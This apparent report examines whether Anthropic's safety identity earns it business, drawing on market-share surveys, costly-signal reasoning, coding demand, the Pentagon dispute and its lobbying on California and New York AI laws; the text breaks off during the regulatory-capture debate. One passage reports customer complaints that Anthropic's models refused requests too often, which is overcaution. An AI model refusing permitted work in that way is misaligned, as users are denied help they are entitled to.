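# Safety as a Brand: Does a Safety Identity Pay for Frontier AI Companies?

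## What a safety brand is and how it could make money

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. All three talk about the risks of AI, but a lab can also make its care about those risks part of what it sells. It then has a safety brand, which is a public identity as more careful about AI risk than its rivals, whether or not its conduct matches. Labs build this identity through speeches, policies, advertisements and documents such as system cards, which they publish with new models to report their capabilities, tests and risks. When a company presents itself or its product as safer than its conduct justifies, critics call it safety-washing.

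The main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and describes itself on its home page as "an AI safety and research company". Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, called it "a $1 trillion public company". Observers disagree about how much its safety identity contributed to its growth.

### Anthropic's founding and the race to the top

Before Anthropic, Dario Amodei was vice president for research at OpenAI, where he helped discover the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled concluding at the time that models would come to matter for economies and national security, and that OpenAI's leaders were not taking the job of building them well seriously enough. Perrigo reports in *Inside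 Anthropic* that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, and that seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them.

*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes how Anthropic's founders justify building a technology they fear. They argue that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful labs take part, so careful labs should be at the frontier, where they can lead other labs to be more careful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In outline, a careful lab sells a model good enough to win business, and some customers and staff choose the lab because of its safety practices. Rivals notice and adopt similar practices, which governments may later write into law.

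Amodei's example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which Anthropic tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but Dubach points out that the labs faced similar regulatory pressure and may have developed them in parallel. Competition may also address some risks better than others. *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that unreliable models upset customers and that labs then hurry to fix them. But customers aren't complaining today about a catastrophe that some future model might cause.

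The theory assumes that care about risk earns a lab money, because otherwise its rivals would have no business reason to take the same care. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money".

### Who might pay for safety

A safety brand has five audiences. Business customers may buy from the lab that seems least likely to leak their data or embarrass them. Consumers may subscribe to an app because they trust the company behind it. Researchers and engineers may turn down better-paid jobs elsewhere. Investors who share the mission, or who expect fewer disasters, may invest on good terms. Some of Anthropic's earliest money came from backers with ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic AI risk seriously early on. Governments may give a lab contracts and more freedom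 to act, since officials who trust it may listen to it when they write the rules.

These audiences do not all want to hear the same thing. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That willingness might appeal more to a recruit than to a shareholder.

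Amodei himself links safety work to sales. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that he speaks of "synergies" between the company's safety research and building models that appeal to enterprises. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei said. In its sales material *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, Anthropic says safety research leads to "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines".

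"Safety" here can mean either reliability or protection against catastrophe. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's Americas operation, told Kahn that customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked, which is reliability. The RSP deals with dangers such as a model that helps an unskilled person make a biological weapon. The two overlap, and Kahn credits some of Claude's better performance to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training a model on a written set of principles. But a bank that picks Claude because it invents fewer facts is not necessarily paying for protection against catastrophe. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and hallucination as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53% pointed to privacy and security.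 These are concerns about everyday safety and are not evidence of demand for protection against catastrophe.

### Costly signals and cheap claims

None of the five audiences can check a company's intentions directly, and any lab can say it cares about safety. This explains the interest in costly signals, which are actions that show commitment because a company without it would find them too expensive to copy.

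A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a reputation for care brings a lab $50 million in extra profit. The lab publishes a safety pledge that costs it $1 million in staff time. A rival with no interest in safety would happily publish the same pledge, spending $1 million to gain $50 million, so observers learn nothing from it. Now suppose the lab refuses, on safety grounds, a contract worth $200 million. An indifferent rival that copied the refusal would give up $200 million to gain $50 million, a loss of $150 million, and so it takes the contract. Only a lab that values keeping its limits at more than $150 million turns the money down. (The size is realistic: in July 2025, Kahn reported, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth $200 million.)

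But if the value of the reputation rose to $300 million, the refusal would be profitable for every lab, including one that cares only about profit. A given sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence that a lab cares about safety when a safety brand is more valuable.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals into four kinds in 2023:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that the sender would pay a price for breaking.
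- Sunk costs: costs priced in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: costs that fall due in the future, such as continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs: money paid up front that the sender may partly win back, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Anthropic's best-known signal of its commitment to safety is its delay in releasing the first Claude. It finished training the model in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo judged that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and many people in the AI safety community took it as proof of commitment. When an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing", he cited the delay and years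 of research, with no commercial value at the time, into the inner workings of models. But Amodei could not have known in mid-2022 how large the chatbot market would become, so the sacrifice he knowingly made was probably smaller than the eventual loss.

Dubach puts more weight on November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger, and he declined both. He gave up a lot by refusing, but the refusal has explanations other than safety, since he already ran a fast-growing company and had left OpenAI over a lack of trust.

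### Four accounts of where the money comes from

Anthropic's leaders believe that safety attracts customers. In Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, says, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce offers better evidence, because he reports a specific reason from actual buyers. He told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure than its competitors. However, Salesforce is also an investor in Anthropic.

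Others credit the product and its distribution, and see safety as incidental to the sale. Much of the evidence for this view is in the same article. Claude had led almost all the public coding benchmarks until shortly before the article appeared, and Kahn writes that Claude Code, a tool for software developers that Anthropic launched in February 2025, "supercharged" adoption. The design company Figma chose Claude for one of its products because of the quality of its code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for work on spreadsheets and presentations because Claude did it better. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic and built Claude into AWS, the world's largest cloud service, so that companies could easily use the model with data they already kept there.

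A more hostile view is that the brand is marketing, or a route to regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by burdening its rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win support for rules that it was best placed to meet. Amodei had already rejected that charge when Perrigo raised it, saying that much of what Anthropic advocates would not help large companies. Other critics think Anthropic is not cautious enough. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, speaks of a "veneer of safety" in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) argues that Anthropic brands itself as safe while racing towards recursive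 self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable AI systems with little human direction.

Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, sympathises with the cynics who see Anthropic's warnings about its own models as scare-mongering. But he thinks that the company believes in its commitment to safety, and that this belief gives it "license to aggressively favor its business". On this reading, sincerity is a commercial asset. Whether Anthropic is sincere is still a separate question from whether the brand makes money, and someone who calls the brand clever marketing is close to conceding that it works.

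Finally, the brand may cost more than it earns. Dubach argues that safety is a constraint at Anthropic's present size rather than a lasting competitive advantage. He says it brings legal exposure, slows releases in some product categories and reduces the number of customers the company can serve. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers complained about how often Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models refused requests, and that the company set about loosening some safeguards. Anthropic had also at first required the storage of customer data for safety monitoring, which conflicts with zero data retention, a contract term under which the vendor does not store a customer's prompts and outputs.

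The dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude is another possible cost. It led the US government to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a vendor threatens national security systems. The designation restricts government and contractor use of the vendor's products. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors the fight could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Because a prospectus lists possible risks, the warning doesn't measure any actual loss.

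Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that talking about safety can also hurt a company's public image. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. She accepts that Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, enterprise buyers and investors, but thinks they frighten everybody else. The polls she cites measure distrust of AI in general, so they cannot show that Anthropic lost customers by talking about risk.

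A reputation for safety and a good product can both help win the same sale. Don Permezel of nCino, which makes banking software, says in Anthropic's sales sheet that one of his first questions about each vendor was about its trust and security policy, where Anthropic seemed to be ahead. The model's performance then impressed him as well. Anthropic chose this testimonial, so it doesn't show how common such buyers are, but the order of events is plausible. A security review eliminates some vendors, and the best model wins among the rest. Such a sale depends on both reputation and performance, so it is meaningless to ask what percentage of it safety earned.

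### Why the cause is hard to show

Anthropic had the safety identity, strong coding models and cloud partnerships at the same time, so its rise among business customers is compatible with almost any of these accounts. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since he left OpenAI had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" between two ways of running a lab. But the two companies also differ in their models, prices, cloud partners and the kind of customer they pursue, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of how each is run.

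The causes also affect one another. Kahn reports that Anthropic's mission made it easier to keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the people who stayed built a better coding model, part of the brand's effect reached customers through product quality. An analyst who compared only labs with equally good models would miss that part. Strong sales, in turn, pay for safety research and give the company's warnings a larger audience.

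The most useful evidence comes from moments when one of these things changed and the others mostly stayed the same. One example is the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was a slowdown for the company. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. The company still had its safety identity, so this points towards the product as the cause. But he also mentions the data-retention problem and a possible seasonal dip, so the effect of model quality can't be isolated.

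The reverse case would be a conspicuous act of caution, or a retreat from one, with no important model release around the same time. If safety sells, a costly refusal should bring in customers and a broken promise should drive some away. If sales hardly changed after either, that would suggest safety was incidental. If a refusal lost more business than it attracted, that would support the view that the brand is a burden.

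If a safety brand attracts customers, the effect should be strongest among banks, hospitals and insurers, and those customers should stay when a rival offers an equally good model for less. If Claude sells because of its coding ability, software companies should be the main buyers, and they should leave when another lab's model overtakes it. Two common measures of sales can give different results. The paid adoption rate is the share of businesses in a sample that paid a given vendor in a given month, whatever the amount. Spend share is the share of all money spent in a market that goes to one vendor. A few software firms with huge coding bills can raise a vendor's spend share while most businesses buy elsewhere, so a preference for safety among ordinary buyers would be easier to see in the adoption rate.

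Judging whether Anthropic's safety brand is a pretence requires looking beyond sales figures to what the company does when a commitment becomes expensive, and to whether the rules it lobbies for would bind it as tightly as its competitors.

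## Anthropic's rise among business customers, 2023 to 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic received 55% of business spending on direct access to language models and OpenAI received 31%, according to Menlo Ventures' annual market report, *2026* (2026). Three years earlier, OpenAI had about half of that market and Anthropic had 12%. Anthropic's accounts confirm that it grew very fast. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion from the amended S-1, compared with the $16.8 billion first reported. But revenue doesn't show a company's market share or why its customers chose it. Analysts rely on surveys and payment records to estimate market share, and two of the three organisations behind the best-known figures have invested in a lab they rank.

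### Who measured it, and how

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, is an investor in Anthropic, and a banner on the web page of its 2026 report congratulates Anthropic on its IPO. In the previous edition, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated Anthropic's share of API spending at 40%, up from 24% in 2024 and 12% in 2023. An API is the connection through which a customer's own software sends work to a model, and the customer pays for what it uses. The estimates do not come from bills. For the 2025 edition, Menlo asked about 500 US decision-makers what proportion of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each application, and compared the totals with published financial results.

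Menlo's mid-2025 figure of 32% is a share of usage, so it isn't comparable with the 24% and 40% figures, which are shares of spending. It comes from a survey of 150 technical leaders (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Shares of usage and spending can differ widely. In the 2026 report, open-source models, which anyone can download and run, had 19% of usage and 4% of spending.

Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, got a different result. In its survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies, OpenAI came first, with about 56% of spending (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). OpenAI's models were in live use at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. The firm is an investor in OpenAI and discloses this in the article.

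The third set of figures comes from Ramp, which sells company cards and bill-payment software and so can see what its customers buy. It publishes each lab's paid adoption rate. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) puts Anthropic's rate at 0.03% in June 2023 and 7.94% in April 2025. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had taken the lead, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported a somewhat wider lead in October.

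| Source | Figures | What they measure | Sample | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues; Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 12% (2023), 24% (2024), 40% (late 2025), 55% (November 2026) | Estimated share of API spending | About 500 US decision-makers in the 2025 edition | Investor in Anthropic |
| Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% (mid-2025) | Share of usage | 150 technical leaders at large companies and funded startups | Investor in Anthropic |
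| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI about 56% (January 2026) | Share of respondents' spending on models | 100 executives at companies with revenue of $500 million or more; no AI coding startups | Investor in OpenAI |
| VentureBeat; Ramp | Anthropic 8% (April 2025); Anthropic 34.4%, OpenAI 32.3% (April 2026) | Paid adoption rate, original method | More than 50,000 US businesses that use Ramp | Ramp sells the cards and software behind the data |
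| Kharazian | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% (October 2026) | Paid adoption rate, revised method | More than 70,000 US businesses that use Ramp | As above |

Each investor's figures favour the lab it has invested in, though differences between the samples explain at least some of the gap. Menlo's mid-2025 survey included startups that build AI applications, while Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding startups, whose products make heavy use of models like Claude. Both firms found that Anthropic was gaining ground. Wang and colleagues found that it had gained more since May 2025 than any other frontier lab, a result that Andreessen Horowitz, as an investor in OpenAI, had no reason to exaggerate.

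Ramp's last two figures in the table were calculated with different methods. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a new method in June that captures more of what large customers pay. It reported that Anthropic rose 2.5 points in May to 41.0%, while OpenAI slipped 0.1 points to 39.5%. Those changes imply revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so under the new method Anthropic took the lead in May, a month later than Ramp first announced. The change of method also accounts for about four points of the apparent climb from 34.4% to 44.8%.

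Ramp's customers aren't typical either. Kitson (2026) notes in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that many are technology companies and that the data miss large corporations that manage their expenses with other providers, such as American Express. The index also undercounts Google, because many businesses get its Gemini models as part of an office software package.

A vendor can lead in spend share and trail in paid adoption, as an invented example shows. Of 100 businesses, 40 pay vendor B $1,000 a month each, for a total of $40,000. Ten pay vendor A. Eight of these are small firms that pay $1,000 each, and two are software companies that pay $100,000 each because their engineers run coding tools all day. Vendor A therefore receives $208,000, or 84% of the spending, but has a paid adoption rate of 10%, against 40% for vendor B. If the two software companies switched to vendor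 B, vendor A's spend share would fall to 3%, but its adoption rate would only fall to 8%.

Actual spending is about as concentrated. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Spending can also grow without a rise in adoption. In October 2026, Anthropic's adoption rate rose by 1.1 points while OpenAI's was flat, but spending on tokens, the small units of text by which labs bill, grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

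### The case for coding

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's rise is that it had the best coding models when coding became the main thing businesses bought AI for. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted Menlo's November 2024 report, which linked the doubling of Anthropic's share to companies that left OpenAI's GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, once it was the best model available. Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 report traced Anthropic's continued rise through the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Code and the Claude 4 models by May. Anthropic's share of the code generation market was 42% by mid-2025 and 54% by December, according to Tully and colleagues, while OpenAI's was 21% on both dates.

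Menlo estimates that the coding market grew from $550 million in 2024 to $4.0 billion in 2025 and $34.0 billion in 2026. A company with half of a segment growing this quickly will gain share of the whole market even if it wins no customers elsewhere.

Anthropic's overall lead may have depended on coding. If coding made up half of API spending in late 2025 (the true share may be different), Anthropic, with 54% of coding and 40% overall, would have had 26% of everything else. OpenAI, with 21% of coding and 27% overall, would have had 33%, and so would have led outside coding. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among large companies. OpenAI led in general chatbots, knowledge management and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. In those two areas, technology chiefs consistently cited rapid gains in capability as the reason for adopting Anthropic's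 models.

Anthropic's customers also tend to use its newest models. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 75% of them had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in live use, while 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2. Many of OpenAI's customers had kept older models because those still worked well enough. One would expect this difference if businesses chose Anthropic for capability.

The way developers buy software also leaves less room for a safety brand. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users rather than a purchasing department, compared with 7% for traditional software. Their best example is Cursor, a startup's code editor that reached $200 million in revenue before the startup hired anyone to sell to large companies. Cursor's users could choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out. They paid Anthropic indirectly, through Cursor's API bill, and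 many may never have thought about what kind of company Anthropic was.

Menlo sees Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the turning point for 2026. The firm considers Opus 4.5 the first model that could carry out complex, multi-step tasks with little human supervision, which makes it useful as an agent. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agent traffic tripled in the week after the launch. That traffic includes agents that run on other labs' models, and OpenRouter is another of Menlo's investments, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But it fits with what businesses on Ramp were buying. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, even after a decline from the summer's peak. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

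### The case for safety

Menlo also published the best survey evidence for the opposing view, that Anthropic's safety reputation helped it win customers. In the 2024 report that Willison quoted, organisations that moved to a new model most often cited "security and safety considerations" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Anthropic, the lab best known for safety, doubled its market share that year. Believers in the brand can reasonably connect the two, especially since buyers can measure a model's performance themselves but have to take much of a vendor's security on trust.

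The phrase "security and safety" is ambiguous. For a company's IT department, security usually means who can read its data, where the vendor keeps it and whether an attacker could get in. Safety could mean reliability or protection against catastrophe, but few purchasing managers probably had catastrophe in mind. The everyday concerns in the Futurum Group survey also suggest this.

The ranking is also uncertain. Respondents could give more than one reason, and all four answers are within five points of each other. In a sample of 500, about the size of Menlo's 2025 survey, sampling error on each figure would be around four points in either direction. Two of the answers, performance and expanded capabilities, are about how good the model is, so the list doesn't show that safety ranked ahead of product quality as a whole. The answers also weren't only about Anthropic. A company that moved to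 an open-source model on its own computers to keep its data in-house could have given safety as a reason too.

Later surveys suggest that security stopped setting Anthropic apart, if it ever did. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable having a lab host models for them directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. Some preferred the labs' closed models partly for data security. But Wang and colleagues describe this as rising trust in frontier labs in general, naming OpenAI alongside Anthropic. In the same survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy AI from an established supplier when they could, partly because of trust. Such trust helps Microsoft, which still led in business AI applications, more than it helps a young lab with a safety policy.

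In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of respondents had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Menlo concluded that companies switch for performance, not price. But most of these switches were upgrades within one vendor, so the figures give neither side much evidence about how a company chose that vendor in the first place.

In its S-1, Anthropic links safety to its legal structure as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. This structure might reassure a cautious bank that wants a supplier for the next ten years. However, the filing also describes ways in which safety decisions could lose Anthropic business. Nolan reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute could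 lead customers to demand extra contractual protections, and Mowshowitz points to a passage on the data-retention problem. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, which would mean that its business depends on staying ahead in capability.

### Could the brand matter without safety?

In March 2026, Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, by its lead economist Ara Kharazian, suggested another explanation. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper than Claude Code and roughly as good, arguably better on some benchmarks. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it limited usage on every plan. Yet Anthropic's adoption rate had just risen 4.9 percentage points in a month to 24.4%, and it was winning about 70% of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time.

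When two business products perform about equally well, the cheaper one often wins. That hadn't happened, so Kharazian wondered whether Anthropic had become "cool". The essay compares the choice between Claude and ChatGPT to the blue and green message bubbles on an iPhone, which show who else owns one. It mentions that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had started using Claude after a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department.

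First-time buyers have little experience of either product, so they have to rely on reputation, which need not be a reputation for safety. The same essay says that Anthropic's early fans were engineers, enthusiasts and "the 'AI guy' on your team", who then spread Claude to everyone else. These people may have admired Anthropic's principles or just liked its coding tool, and a newcomer who follows their advice is responding to the brand in either case.

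It is also doubtful that the two products were equal. Benchmarks miss differences that people notice when they use a tool every day. Wang and colleagues mention that developers' ratings of Microsoft's Copilot dropped by 48 points after those developers tried Cursor.

Better evidence for a brand effect came two months later. In the article that announced Anthropic's lead, Ramp said that Claude had got worse, with frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with its answers. Codex did the same tasks for less, and switching cost almost nothing. Anthropic's adoption rate still rose by 3.8 points in April, which is hard to explain if buyers respond only to the product's current quality.

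There are two reasons not to make too much of it. First, Ramp argues that businesses may follow early adopters with a delay, so some of April's new customers were probably acting on what they had heard about Claude in the winter. Second, a company can count as an adopter while spending very little. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $11.38 per employee on AI in May, about the price of one subscription seat, and a company can keep paying that while its engineers try something else.

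### Model releases, safety news and the summer of 2026

If coding explains Anthropic's growth, the company's share should rise after strong model releases and stall after weak ones. Menlo's figures follow this pattern, but they aren't a proper test of it. Anthropic released major models at least six times between June 2024 and February 2026, so almost any increase would have come soon after a release.

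On Ramp's original method, Anthropic's biggest monthly gain came in March 2026, when adoption rose 6.3 points to 30.6%. That month, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. The timing is consistent with a costly refusal attracting customers, but Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in early February, agents were spreading quickly, and February's gain had already set a record. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes only that businesses "shrugged it off". The designation didn't stop Anthropic's growth among ordinary businesses, but the figures can't show whether the refusal added to it.

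Anthropic's gains then shrank to 3.8 points in April, 2.5 in May and 1.4 in June. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put Anthropic at 42.4% and OpenAI at 39.5% in June. Anthropic still had its safety identity, but the publicity from the Pentagon dispute may have faded.

Then OpenAI recovered. Kitson reported in August that it was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Kitson reports Kharazian's view that developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while a high price and rules on data storage hurt Anthropic's Fable model. Mowshowitz adds that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Cheap open-source models do not seem to have been the cause, since Kharazian found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used the platforms that provide such models.

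OpenAI's recovery is the clearest evidence for the product explanation, but paid adoption changed little. In July, Anthropic's adoption rate was almost 44% and OpenAI's was about 40%. September's rates, calculated from October's figures, were 43.7% and 40.6%. Anthropic's lead therefore narrowed from nearly four points to about three, before widening to 4.2 in October. Anthropic lost momentum but few customers, which could be explained by brand loyalty or by the low cost of keeping a few subscriptions.

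SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, does not market itself as the careful choice. In February 2026 fewer than 2% of businesses on Ramp paid for its products. In October 6.3% did, after a rise of 2.2 points in one month, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian credits a strong coding tool, a popular consumer agent and a lot of computing power, and thinks SpaceXAI could be the next Anthropic. So a lab can grow quickly among businesses without a safety identity. But SpaceXAI is still much smaller than Anthropic. Its 6.3% is below the 8% Anthropic had in April 2025, and it is unknown whether such a lab could reach 40%.

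Google's decline is also consistent with the coding account. Among the large companies in Wang and colleagues' survey, Gemini was strong in most uses but had a noticeably smaller share in coding. According to Menlo Ventures, Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in the year when spending on coding grew rapidly, even though Google has an established name and sells software to a great many businesses.

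### Regulated industries and customers with several vendors

To test whether the safety brand matters most in regulated industries, one can look at the adoption rates by sector that Ramp published for March 2026, when OpenAI was still ahead overall. Anthropic led in three sectors:

| Sector | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, including software | 63% | 54% | 9 points |
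| Finance | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
| Professional services | 47% | 44% | 3 points |

OpenAI led in every other sector, presumably including health care. The finance figure gives the safety account some support and is consistent with what Salesforce said about its customers. But Anthropic's largest lead was in software, which fits the coding account, and the three sectors where it led also used AI the most. "Finance" on Ramp probably includes many startups and investment firms whose needs are very different from a large bank's. Anthropic also did unusually well among venture-backed companies, where it led by 66% to 59%. Such companies adopt new tools early, and nothing suggests that they are especially cautious.

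Most of Anthropic's customers also buy from its rivals, which weakens the brand explanation. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Combining this with the original April adoption rates gives a rough estimate that 44% of all businesses on Ramp paid at least one of the two labs and 23% paid both, so roughly two thirds of Anthropic's customers were also customers of OpenAI. Large companies spread their spending even more widely, and in Wang and colleagues' survey 81% were using or testing models from three or more families.

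A business that thought OpenAI was dangerously careless would probably stop paying it, though it could instead send its most sensitive work to Claude and use ChatGPT for the rest. Ramp's records show which vendors a company paid, but not which tasks it gave each one.

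## Lobbying for AI regulation and the political backlash

Lawmakers are another audience for a safety brand, and since 2024 Anthropic has asked them for increasingly strict rules for companies like itself. California and New York have passed laws that it supported. Trump administration officials accused the company of shaping regulation for its own benefit. By October 2026, it was warning investors that its views on safety could bring political trouble.

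### What Anthropic asked lawmakers for

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. Most of the burden would have fallen on the largest labs. But because the threshold was based on training cost rather than revenue, the bill could also have applied to a well-funded startup with no sales.

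Anthropic did not support California's SB 1047 as first written. It asked legislators to hold developers liable for catastrophes that happened instead of enforcing standards beforehand. After the bill was amended, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's push for a weaker bill is hard to reconcile with both its admirers' view that it champions strict rules and its critics' view that it wants heavy rules to crush competitors.

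The next attempt, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. McKay points out in *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* that many labs already followed these practices voluntarily. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The penalties are small for a frontier lab. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported a maximum penalty of $10 million under the bill, and the final law allows up to $1 million per violation.

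New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious incident. Anthropic was lukewarm at first. In June 2025 Clark complained that the draft was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, which she signed in December 2025 (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support.

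Anthropic has also fought federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed the ban, as 404 Media reported, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have restricted state legislatures, not AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said it would oppose pre-emption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

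Anthropic (2026) set out its current proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which it published in June and addressed mainly to the US federal government. Under the framework, large developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to an unredacted copy. The evaluator could publish its disagreements. Fines for skipping the tests or reports would grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

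The framework also offers one option for how a government could stop a dangerous model. An agency might fine the developer, prohibit further releases until the developer fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court first and says policymakers could start with something lighter. Amodei was blunter in an essay published alongside the framework, writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

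### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied to a post in which Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

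On this view, a company with billions in revenue and a large safety staff can afford to follow strict rules and a startup can't, so Anthropic ends up with fewer competitors.

A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. According to The Decoder, he called his support for SB 53 a practical response to the lack of federal progress and said that the bill affected only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he also listed the company's partnerships with federal agencies and said he believed that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company,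 as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

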